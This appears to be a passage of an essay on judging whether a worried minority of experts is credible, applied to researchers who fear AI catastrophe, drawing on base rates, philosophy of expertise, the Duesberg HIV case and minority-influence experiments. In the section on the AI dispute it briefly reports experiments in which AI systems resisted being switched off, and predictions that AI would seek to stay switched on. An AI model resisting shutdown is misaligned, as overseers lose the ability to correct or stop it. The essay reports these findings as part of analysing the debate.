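Suppose, to use invented numbers, that minorities of experts issue 200 warnings over a century and 10 turn out to be right. People remember 9 of these 10, because historians and film-makers like to tell such stories, but they remember only 10 of the 190 that were wrong. Of the 19 warnings they remember, 9 (47%) were right, compared with 5% of all 200.

The distortion is easiest to see in odds:

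remembered odds = true odds × (chance of remembering a right warning / chance of remembering a wrong one)

Here the true odds that a warning is right are 10 to 190. People remember 90% of the right warnings and about 5.3% of the wrong ones, so a right warning is about 17 times as likely to be remembered. Among the warnings people remember, the odds are therefore about 9 to 10.

If people remembered warnings in the same way but only 2 of the 200 had been right, 15% of the warnings they remembered would be right ones. With 40 right, the figure would be 81%. Researchers could calculate the true rate from the remembered one only if they knew how much better people remember the warnings that proved right, and nobody has measured that. Even a hundred more famous successes like the warnings about ozone and lead would not reveal the base rate, the share of all such warnings that prove right.

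People can also remember wrong warnings better than right ones. Someone who collects embarrassing predictions might know 2 of the 10 right warnings and 100 of the 190 wrong ones, and conclude that minorities are right 2% of the time. They would probably also count the warnings about the year-2000 problem as wrong.

It is also unclear which warnings to count. If every alarming letter to a magazine qualifies, the share that prove right will be tiny. Warnings that a large part of a field takes seriously may prove right much more often, but nobody seems to have counted those separately. So there is no reliable base rate to apply to the researchers who fear an AI catastrophe.

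One good historical example is enough to show that a worried minority may be right, and it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a majority settles the matter. But no number of examples can show that this minority is probably right, so comparing worried AI researchers to either Stewart or Ehrlich doesn't show how likely they are to be right.

Going beyond the base rate requires evidence about AI itself. If the base rate were 5%, and researchers found evidence that is ten times as common with true warnings as with false ones, the probability that the warning is true would rise to about 34%. Even a 5% probability could justify some precautions if the possible loss were large enough.

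### Crying wolf

False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings that are true. Animals quickly learn to ignore false alarms. In an experiment described in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played recorded alarm calls to magpies in Western Australia. When there was no snake, the birds spent 59% of their time on watch after the first call and 9% after the eighth. When there was a snake, they spent 72% of their time on watch after the first call and 56% after the eighth.

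People who work with alarms can react in a similar way. To avoid missing anything, engineers usually set safety alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, so most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which operators came to trust such alarms less and responded to them more slowly or less often. The evidence on drivers is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, and mentions simulator studies in which more false alarms did not change how often drivers responded.

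The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

People who give warnings can lose even more trust by missing a real danger than by raising a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a volcano in Guadeloupe, with the failure to warn people effectively before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia in 1985. No major eruption followed in Guadeloupe, but people later judged the evacuation justified. The Colombian eruption killed about 23,000 people, and the authorities were criticized for years.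 The paper adds that people lose trust fastest when they hear each alert as a firm prediction, and that warnings can stay credible if those who issue them are open about the uncertainty.

Most of this evidence concerns repeated alarms from one source about one kind of danger. Warnings about AI come from many people, and we don't know how much one person's mistakes reduce trust in the others. But readers may well judge them all together. Reason's obituary of Ehrlich treats his warnings about species loss as one more false alarm in a long series that includes his failed famine forecasts, although the two claims rest on different evidence.

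The wording of news reports also affects how many false alarms readers think they have heard. A researcher who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance this century is not wrong if nothing terrible happens by 2030. But if a headline turns her estimate into "AI will wipe out humanity", readers may remember it as a failed prediction and take the next warning less seriously.

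## Telling a credible expert minority from a fringe

A reader who can't tell from past cases whether a warning is right may instead ask whether the people giving it are a credible minority or fringe contrarians. Fringe contrarians are dissenters whose claims lack the evidence, competence or engagement with criticism that their field requires. Philosophers have proposed tests for telling the two apart that she can use without understanding the science.

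### Tests for a non-expert

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and posts
- their interests and biases
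- their track records

A novice usually can't judge a technical argument, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks answering them all is some sign of greater knowledge, though the expert who does so may just be good at debating. Experts' interests are easier to look up, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

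Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but everyone there will know when the day comes.

Counting the experts on each side is less useful than it seems. Suppose expert X accepts a claim. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

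P(X accepts the claim, if it is true) / P(X accepts the claim, if it is false)

Suppose X would accept the claim 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. X's acceptance then triples the odds that the claim is true, so a novice who began at 50% should move to 75%. Now suppose Y, a follower of X, repeats X's opinions 80% of the time, whether they are true or false. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the novice should stay at 75%. If Y had instead studied the question independently and were as reliable as X, the novice should move up to 90%.

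A second expert's agreement can add evidence even if that expert didn't reach the view independently. Goldman gives weight to someone who hears the first expert's reasons, looks for flaws in them and would have rejected a bad argument. A researcher who signs a warning about AI because Geoffrey Hinton signed it therefore adds almost nothing to Hinton's signature, while one who first tried to refute him adds something. The same is true of researchers who dismiss the danger because their colleagues do.

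Another philosopher, Anderson (2011), argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anybody with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. She ranks speakers on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field. She distrusts people who have a financial stake, quote selectively, misrepresent their opponents, avoid peer review (checks by other specialists before publication), or repeat a claim without answering a refutation. For example, someone may insist that no fossils link one species to another, hear a palaeontologist list a series of early whales, and then repeat the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still tell that this person has stopped arguing rationally.

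Anderson advises laypeople to accept a conclusion once the vast majority of trustworthy experts agree on it, even if a handful dissent, and to suspend judgement until then.

Other philosophers are less hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably reach better-justified opinions in this way.

The sociologists Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo proposed a test based on how dissenters work. In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (2017), which is mostly about physics, they describe fringe scientists who have their own journals and conferences but value independence so highly that they seldom settle disagreements or build on each other's theories. Policymakers can use this test without deciding who is right. Its weakness is that people can cooperate for years on a false theory.

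### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg's claim that HIV does not cause AIDS was wrong and did great harm, but he would have passed several of these tests. He was a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a leading expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first medicine used against HIV.

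| Test | Duesberg in 1987 | Duesberg by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Member of the US National Academy of Sciences | The same |
| Financial interest | None obvious | None obvious |
| Peer review | Had published his claim in a respected journal | Had published several more papers |
| Agreement | Very few AIDS researchers | Very few, and more than 5,000 scientists and doctors had signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS |
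| Answers to critics | The argument had barely begun | Long replies, but no change of mind |
| Evidence | Nobody knew exactly how HIV damages the immune system | Several kinds of study contradicted him |

Some of the best evidence came from people with haemophilia, many of whom had caught HIV from the injections they needed to help their blood clot. If the virus were harmless, infected and uninfected patients should have died at about the same rate. In 1995 Sarah Darby and her colleagues reported that among British men with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 of the uninfected died each year, while the rate among the infected had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s.

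Soon anybody could see that Duesberg was wrong. In 1996 doctors began treating patients with combinations of drugs that attack HIV, and American AIDS deaths fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997. Goldman also mentions this kind of evidence. A novice who can't repair a machine can still see that it works after an expert has fixed it.

Anderson uses the denial that HIV causes AIDS as an example of a crackpot theory, but her test for answering critics is hard to apply to Duesberg because he did answer them. A layperson could see that he replied with arguments, but not whether the arguments were good. Published papers were also a poor guide. Collins has pointed out that AIDS researchers had stopped taking Duesberg seriously by the late 1990s, though his papers still looked respectable to outsiders. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, was one such outsider, and he appointed Duesberg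 to an advisory panel in 2000. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people died because Mbeki's government was slow to provide HIV drugs.

The only easy test Duesberg failed from the start was agreement from other specialists. Alice Stewart was right about the danger of X-rays in pregnancy, but she would have failed the same test when she first warned about it.

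### The tests applied to AI

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are worried, and Yann LeCun, who isn't, all belong on Anderson's top level. The Turing Award that all three share is a better measure of their standing in AI than Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. LeCun also did research in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs.

None of these AI researchers is an expert on every part of the question, because the chance of catastrophe also depends on how governments, companies and criminals behave. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy means that AI researchers may know little about AI safety. That is fair, but specialists in AI safety may know just as little about governments.

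The alarmed minority as a whole doesn't look like a fringe by Collins and colleagues' test. Its members work at the same universities and companies as their unworried colleagues and publish in the same places. In 2024 *Science* published a paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors on managing extreme AI risks. Some of the earlier writing on catastrophe, including much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, appeared on websites without peer review. Anderson would count that against him, but not against the mainstream researchers who now share his concern. The minority is also far larger than Duesberg's. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* acknowledges that dissent by a significant proportion of experts makes things difficult for everyone, and that the best way to handle it isn't obvious.

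All three men have interests that could affect their judgement. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and his warnings cast doubt on the value of his own life's work. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and needs donors who take the danger seriously. LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the fear of extinction. He then left to start a company developing an alternative to language models, the technology behind chatbots, so he benefits if people believe his claim that language models are a dead end. But Bengio was already worried when he founded LawZero, and LeCun doubted language models before he started his company.

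Both sides answer their critics, though a novice may find one side more persuasive. LeCun argued with Bengio and Stuart Russell online in 2019 about whether an advanced AI system would try to preserve itself, and he debated Bengio on stage in 2023. In 2024, Bengio published a long reply to arguments against taking AI safety seriously.

Their track records don't settle the matter either. All three were right to keep working on neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up on them. Since then, Hinton has overestimated AI's progress and LeCun has underestimated it, each at least once. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could, but hospitals still need radiologists. In January 2022 LeCun said a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes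 the table. Language models could answer such questions by the following year.

Predictions about how AI systems behave are more relevant to the two sides' disagreement. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, almost whatever their goals were. Experiments in which AI systems resisted being switched off give the worried side only modest support, because the systems may have been imitating stories about rebellious machines in their training text.

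### Do the worried know more?

Field wanted to know whether researchers who know the ideas behind AI safety worry more about catastrophe. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, and 111 researchers and graduate students answered. One idea he asked about was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

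Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field found a larger gap with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 respondents were in the first group, so the 15% is about four people.

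Field suggests that some researchers may be sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, not because they disagree with it. If he is right, the worried researchers are better informed, and a novice has a reason to trust them more. But the worry may also come first, since people who fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary, just as believers in astrology probably know more of its terms than other people do. And some sceptics know the ideas well, such as LeCun, whose argument in 2019 was about instrumental convergence.

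The correlation could even come from the roughly ten respondents who were AI safety researchers. Field found most of them through the fellowship programme that funded his survey. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. If they were also more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, by one and a half to two standard deviations, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18 to −0.24, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred.

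Field also ran a small experiment to test more directly whether knowledge produces concern. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. This is weak evidence against Field's explanation, because only 87 people reached that part of the survey and a short extract can't make anyone knowledgeable. Grace's much larger 2023 survey is a stronger reason for doubt, since respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as respondents overall.

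To separate the two explanations, somebody would need to follow the same researchers for several years and see whether they learned the ideas before or after they became worried.

### How the public judges dissenting scientists

People say they judge experts by roughly the same criteria as the philosophers do. In *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, Johnson asked Americans to rate 22 clues to which group of disagreeing scientists is right. They rated experience, the quality of the research and credentials highest. But when people have to choose a side, the majority's opinion is also one of the clues that influence them most. Calling the alarmed researchers a minority may therefore reduce readers' trust in them before those readers have seen any arguments.

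People are worse at noticing when several sources repeat one another. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on one original source as when each relied on a different one. Readers are therefore unlikely to apply Goldman's warning about followers unless a journalist tells them where the opinions come from.

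A critic's expertise affects readers more than a critic's motives do. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 320 people in total. Participants read short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and somebody else called it debatable. The critic was sometimes an expert in the subject and sometimes an expert in another field, such as a microbiologist commenting on evolutionary ecology. In all three experiments, people trusted the scientist more when the critic came from another field.

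The researchers also gave some critics a vested interest, such as a job with a company that makes weight-loss pills. Among students, average trust in the original scientist was 6.32 out of 10 when the critic had a vested interest and 6.05 otherwise. The other two groups mostly ignored the critic's interest. All the claims were politically neutral, so people may pay more attention to motives in a heated dispute like the one about AI.

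Scientists may lose public trust when their conclusions suit them. *Values in environmental research* tested this with scientists who stated their values and then gave a conclusion about BPA, a chemical used in plastics. In the first experiment, people trusted scientists less in three of four comparisons when the conclusion matched the stated values, but in the second they did so in only one comparison. If the effect is real, it should make people trust Hinton, whose warning goes against his career, more than an activist who gives the same warning.

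Scientists also can't easily avoid seeming to have a motive. *Controversy matters* describes an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported recent findings. The impression was stronger when the scientist argued for a solution.

Readers also explain the same dispute differently. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues found in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* that people with little education were most likely to blame incompetence, while people who considered themselves well informed tended to blame financial or ideological bias. Highly educated people were most likely to think the subject was just complex or unpredictable. An article that says only that AI experts disagree may therefore leave some readers thinking that half of them are incompetent and others that half are biased.

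According to Field, online arguments about AI have become tribal, with names such as "doomer" for the worried and "accelerationist" for people who want faster progress. "Doomer" is inaccurate whether or not it persuades anyone, because it lumps together a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and one who sees a 99% chance. Such labels may do less damage than people fear, since the psychologist Michael Wood found in 2016 that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory", a harsher label, did not make people believe it less. But his finding may not apply to "doomer", which describes a person rather than a claim.

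### Manufactured doubt

Many people have good reason to distrust scientists who contradict most of their colleagues. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity to make the harm from smoking seem uncertain. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. A few of the scientists who helped the companies later cast doubt on global warming. The best known was Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Anderson would rank him low on both subjects, because his reputation came from other work.

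*Who Speaks for Science?* describes a related trick, in which imitators of science encourage people to believe they can judge the evidence for themselves, then give them a misleading selection of it. People who have learned to spot such campaigns may be suspicious of any small group of scientists who disagree with the majority.

That suspicion can mislead them about AI. Tobacco companies paid for doubt about a danger that most specialists accepted, because doubt delayed regulation. The AI researchers who fear catastrophe warn of a danger that most of their colleagues think unlikely, and many of them want more regulation. Anyone looking for a similar campaign in AI should check who would profit from delaying regulation, which could be companies that agree with the unworried majority.

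Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that AI companies would have a strong financial motive to play down the danger of superintelligence and avoid regulation. He thought that most scepticism about superintelligence was honest, but that a campaign to spread doubt would probably succeed because the subject is so uncertain and sceptical experts are easy to find. In 2025 technology investors and executives put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. This shows that the motive Baum described exists, although paying for election campaigns isn't the same as paying for misleading science. It doesn't show that LeCun or any other sceptic is insincere.

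### The charge that alarm is hype

Critics of the worried side say that AI companies profit from fear. Talk of extinction makes their products sound powerful, and it may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

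Some executives may exaggerate the danger of AI for profit, but that motive explains fewer of the warnings than people who make this charge suggest. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He didn't invent the danger to sell ChatGPT, though he may exaggerate it for profit now.

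Readers can learn more from how a company responds to a proposed law that would restrict it than from its general statements about risk. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and LeCun and Ng opposed it. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that the national government should make such rules, although Altman had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

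OpenAI's opposition fits the suspicion that its leaders' alarm was partly for show, though someone sincere could also oppose a particular bill. Anthropic's cautious support could reflect real concern or a wish to burden competitors. The second explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small competitors could afford to build.

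## How minorities change minds in experiments

A credible minority can still fail to persuade anyone. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied minority influence, in which a few dissenters change the opinion of a larger group. In most of their experiments, the dissenters secretly worked for the experimenter.

### Calling blue slides green

Earlier researchers had mostly studied how majorities make individuals conform. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, and found that people who had just heard several others all give the same obviously wrong answer repeated it about a third of the time. In 1969 Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux tested what happens when the people giving the wrong answer are outnumbered.

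The experimenters put people in groups of six, two of whom were confederates. Everyone first passed a colour test, so nobody could dismiss the confederates as colour-blind. The group then looked at 36 blue slides of varying brightness and named the colours aloud. In some groups the confederates called every slide green. In others they called 24 slides green and 12 blue, according to tutor2u's teaching notes, *Minority Influence*. A control group had no confederates, and its members answered in private.

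| Group | Share of participants' answers that were "green" |
|---|---|
| Confederates always said green | 8.42% |
| Confederates said green two thirds of the time | 1.25% |
| No confederates | 0.25% |

The figures come from Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), in *Minority Influence*, a long review of the research. The effect of the consistent pair was real but small, at about three slides out of 36 per person, and it was uneven. Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, reports that 32% of the participants who sat with the consistent pair said green at least once, so those people must have said it about nine or ten times each on average.

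Participants then took what seemed to be an unrelated vision test, alone, naming the colours of disks that ranged from blue to green. People who had sat with the consistent pair called some bluish disks green, while the control group called them blue. The shift was strongest among those who had never said "green" aloud. Moscovici et al. concluded that a consistent minority had changed how people saw colours as well as what they said. Moscovici later admitted that this was not entirely convincing, because people who had heard the word "green" dozens of times might simply have started using it more.

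In 1976 Moscovici and Lage added groups in which four confederates faced two real participants. Participants answered "green" 40.16% of the time when facing a consistent majority and 10.07% of the time when facing a consistent minority. But only the consistent minority changed people's answers on the later colour test.

### Conversion theory

Moscovici explained this pattern with conversion theory, which says that people respond to majorities and minorities in different ways.

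Someone who disagrees with a majority wonders why she doesn't see what everyone else sees. She compares her answer with theirs and pays little attention to the slide. She may comply in public to avoid standing out, but her private judgment doesn't change, and once she is alone she answers as she did before.

Someone who disagrees with a minority first assumes it is wrong. If its members keep giving the same answer and refuse to compromise, she starts to wonder whether they have noticed something, and checks the slide again. Moscovici called this validation. She still avoids agreeing aloud, because that would make her a deviant too, but her own judgement may have changed.

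A 1985 experiment that Butera and colleagues describe gives this account some support. Participants discussed abortion with people who disagreed with them, then listened to a recording and reported what they had been thinking. As the discussion went on, the negative thoughts of those who faced a lone opponent were increasingly about the arguments. Those who faced three opponents thought more about their relations with the others.

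In *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested whether social influence could change the colour people saw as well as the colour they named. After staring at a colour, people briefly see its complement on a white screen, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. The experimenters showed 46 students a blue slide that a confederate called green. They told some students that 18.2% of earlier participants had agreed with the confederate, and others that 81.8% had. Almost no one in either group called the slide green, and none of the students thought they had been influenced. But the afterimages they reported moved towards red-purple if they had been told that a minority agreed with the confederate, and not if they had been told that a majority did.

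This result did not hold up. If it had, it would have been remarkable evidence that dissenters can change what people see. Moscovici and Personnaz themselves called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established". In *The influence of the minority on perception*, Sorrentino, King and Leo failed to replicate it and found the shift only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Another team found the shift with majorities as well as minorities.

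Martin (1995) suspected that the slide itself had caused the original result, in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*. The slide let through a lot of green light, so people who looked harder at it might see more green. When Martin used a purer blue, the afterimages shifted in the opposite direction, whether the confederate represented a majority or a minority. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (1998) reports five more experiments and traces the shifts to participants' suspicion and to a gradual drift in afterimages over repeated trials. A surprising answer may make people look more carefully, but these studies give no good reason to think that it matters whether the answer comes from a minority.

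Experiments on opinions have produced mixed results. In 1987 Diane Mackie found that people thought harder about a majority's arguments than a minority's, and that the majority's effect on their private opinions lasted at least a week. In 2003 Robin Martin and Miles Hewstone found that which message people examined more closely depended on the subject. British participants examined a majority's message more closely when it argued for something they saw as against their own interests, such as joining the euro, and a minority's more closely when it argued for legalising euthanasia. Minorities can therefore change minds as conversion theory describes, but they often have no effect, and majorities can change private opinions too.

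### Strength, immediacy and number

Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, argued that one theory could explain both kinds of influence. In their social impact theory, the effect of a group on a person depends on three things multiplied together: the strength of its members, such as their status or ability, their immediacy, meaning how close they are in space or time, and their number. Each extra person adds less than the one before:

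impact = s × Nᵗ

Here N is the number of people, s is the impact of one person in that situation, and t is less than 1.

Latané and a colleague tested this on 1,008 people at Ohio State University, who signed "yes" or "no" to questions about local newspapers. Some sheets already had between 1 and 12 signatures on one side. A single signature swayed about 20% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the other side. The effect grew roughly as the cube root of the number of signatures, so eight would have about twice the effect of one. Nobody has tested whether this rule holds for the 2023 statement on AI, but if it did, the statement would have needed about 2,800 signatures to double the effect of its first 350.

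The exact shape of the curve is doubtful. Butera and colleagues cite later research in which a straight line usually fitted the results of such studies just as well. With either shape, Latané and Wolf's theory predicts that a larger minority will always have more effect if nothing else changes. Moscovici and his followers thought instead that a very small minority could have an advantage, because a lone dissenter attracts attention and obviously takes a risk.

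The 1976 results partly support each side. Four confederates influenced spoken answers far more than two did, as Latané and Wolf would expect. But when the four kept changing their answers, they lost much of that advantage, and the share of green answers they drew fell from 40.16% to 12.07%, little more than the consistent pair achieved.

### When the dissenters are wrong

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was more interested in how well people think after hearing a minority's opinion than in whether they adopt it. She argued that people become anxious when a majority disagrees with them, so they concentrate on the majority's answer. Disagreement from a minority, in her view, causes less stress and leaves people free to consider answers that nobody has mentioned.

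In 1983 Nemeth and Joel Wachtler showed groups of six people a simple figure and six more complicated drawings, three of which contained it. The figure was easy to spot in one of the three. Confederates chose that drawing and a difficult one, which in some groups did not contain the figure. When four confederates did this, participants tended to copy both choices. When only two did, participants copied less. They also found more correct drawings that nobody had pointed out, even when the minority's difficult choice was wrong.

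In later experiments, people who had heard a dissenting minority also remembered lists of words better, tried more ways of solving problems and looked for more information on all sides of an issue. These benefits don't depend on the dissenters being right, so they are a reason to let dissenters speak but not evidence that they are right. The AI researchers who fear catastrophe might lead their colleagues to find flaws in AI systems that neither side had thought of, even if the catastrophe would never have happened.

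The benefit also requires people to examine the material themselves. Nemeth's participants had the drawings in front of them and kept searching, but someone who reads a headline about extinction may have no material to examine.

### What 97 experiments found together

A meta-analysis, which combines many studies statistically, is the best test of whether the early results hold. *Minority Influence* (Wood et al., 1994) combined 97 experiments. Minorities had the strongest effect on measures that were both private and indirect. They had a weaker effect when people stated an opinion, publicly or privately, on the minority's actual claim. Minorities that people saw as especially consistent had more influence.

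An indirect measure is one that people don't connect with the message. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, give the example of a speaker who argues that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution. A researcher later asks whether individuals are to blame. Someone who resisted the speaker's claim may still answer this question differently because of it.

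These results support the part of conversion theory that says minorities have effects people don't openly acknowledge. But the theory is wrong to say that majorities produce only public compliance, because they did just as well as minorities on indirect measures and better on direct ones. People agreed with minorities about as much in private as in public, which suggests that they were unwilling to think of themselves as siding with deviants.

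Influence may also explain the finding about consistency, since people who have already been persuaded may look back on the speaker as more consistent. The 1969 experiment is better evidence on this point because the experimenters decided which groups heard consistent answers.

People agreed with a minority more on indirect measures than on direct ones when experimenters presented it as an unusual social group, such as an organisation of radical feminists. The gap disappeared when experimenters described the minority only by a number, such as 18% of the population. Reporting that "36% of researchers" hold a view is closer to the numerical description, while calling the same people "doomers" presents them as a social group that readers may not want to join.

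### A field that lost momentum

Research on minority influence peaked in the 1990s. Prislin's *Minority Influence* (2022) counts 238 empirical studies published between 1960 and 2011, but only 33 from then through 2020, or fewer than four a year. Much of what psychologists know about it therefore comes from older experiments, many done before researchers began to worry seriously about how often psychological findings fail to replicate.

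Moscovici set out to explain how a few people change a society. Prislin argues that most studies instead tested how one person reacts to one message on one day. Such studies can't show how a private doubt spreads until people say it aloud, or how dissenters change their tactics over the years.

One of the few studies to follow the dissenters themselves came from Prislin's group in 2011. Speakers in a minority argued better as listeners came to agree with them, and worse when listeners kept rejecting them. If experts react the same way, a minority's weak arguments may partly result from its long isolation, although that doesn't make the arguments any stronger.

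Prislin also warns against romanticising minorities, and points out that the Nazi movement started as one. Writers on the subject often mention Galileo and the campaigners for women's right to vote, but these examples have the same weakness as lists of famous warnings that came true. Prislin concludes that minorities can influence majorities, but only under "a highly constrained set of circumstances".

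### Experts are an unusual minority

Most of these experiments did not study experts. Wood and colleagues note that psychologists often define a minority as having no special competence or status, to distinguish it from experts and leaders. Latané and Wolf describe the dissenters in the early experiments as "non-elite". In the afterimage experiment, students tended to see the confederate as less competent when she spoke for a minority. But the public sees many of the AI researchers who fear catastrophe as distinguished scientists, even though they are outnumbered in their field.

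In social impact theory, a source's status adds to its strength, so a warning from Geoffrey Hinton should have more effect than the same warning from a stranger. But status may also affect how carefully people think about the warning. Butera and colleagues describe research on problems whose correct answer is hard to find. People who feel incompetent tend to copy a competent source, while a source without authority can lead them to work through the problem. A reader may therefore accept Hinton's estimate because of his status, without examining his reasons. Opinions adopted this way usually change more easily when people hear a new argument or another eminent expert.

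A reader of a news report is also in a different position from the 1969 participants, who were themselves the majority. They sat beside the dissenters, heard them repeat an unpopular answer, and had to answer aloud. The reader belongs to neither group of AI researchers, never sees anyone resist pressure, and can stop reading. Her response also depends partly on whether she feels she has something in common with the dissenters.

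Mackie's 1987 experiments are closer to the reader's situation. American students listened to a recorded discussion of US military policy in which two speakers on opposing sides each gave four arguments, and the two sets were equally persuasive. Mackie then told the students which side most people at their university supported, and those who had disagreed with the majority moved towards it. A news report that gives both sides' arguments and adds that most researchers are unworried might have a similar effect. The effect could be weaker, though, because the majority in Mackie's experiments were the listeners' fellow students.

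Another advantage the slides had over AI was that anybody could look at them again. In a 1984 experiment, Gabriel Mugny told some participants that the task involved optical illusions. The minority did not influence these participants, even on the indirect measure, presumably because they had an easy explanation for its strange answers. People who hear that worried researchers have watched too many science-fiction films get a similar explanation for the researchers' fears, and may never examine their arguments.

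The experiments may apply more to AI researchers than to the public. Unworried researchers are in much the same position as Moscovici's participants, since they work alongside the dissenters and can check their claims. The median answer to Grace's basic extinction question doubled between 2023 and 2024. The minority may have persuaded some colleagues, but AI also improved a great deal in that time, and the two surveys had different participants.

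The 1994 meta-analysis gives little support for the idea that anonymous surveys reveal a conversion that researchers hide in public. A survey question about extinction is private but direct, and minorities changed answers to such questions no more than they changed public answers.

### Firm and visibly open

Several experiments suggest that worried experts would be mistaken to repeat the same warning and never concede anything, even if consistency makes a minority influential.

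In 1974 Nemeth and two colleagues repeated the slide experiment with a change. Some confederates called every slide green. Others said green for the bright slides and green-blue for the dim ones, or the reverse. Participants thought the second group more confident and followed them more often, even though their answers varied, because the answers changed consistently with the brightness of the slides. By the same reasoning, a researcher who raises or lowers her estimate as new evidence comes in can still seem consistent if people can see the rule she is following.

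Mugny's experiments on political messages tested openness more directly. He gave people texts from minority groups such as environmentalists and opponents of the army, and changed only the slogans. A rigid group was "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, and a flexible one was "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers judged both groups equally consistent, but generally openly agreed more with the flexible one. On indirect measures, the two groups usually had about as much influence as each other. In a few studies, a minority that seemed dogmatic drove people further from its position.

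Rigidity probably does harm because it gives people another reason to stop listening. If a speaker would say the same thing whatever the evidence, her persistence is evidence of her character, not of the danger. Moscovici's theory depends on people concluding instead that she persists because she has seen something they missed. Prislin accordingly describes successful dissenters as standing firm while acknowledging other people's positions.

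Mugny thought that a minority should be uncompromising towards those in power and more flexible with the public. An AI researcher could insist that companies let outsiders test their systems, and tell the public that she may be wrong about extinction.

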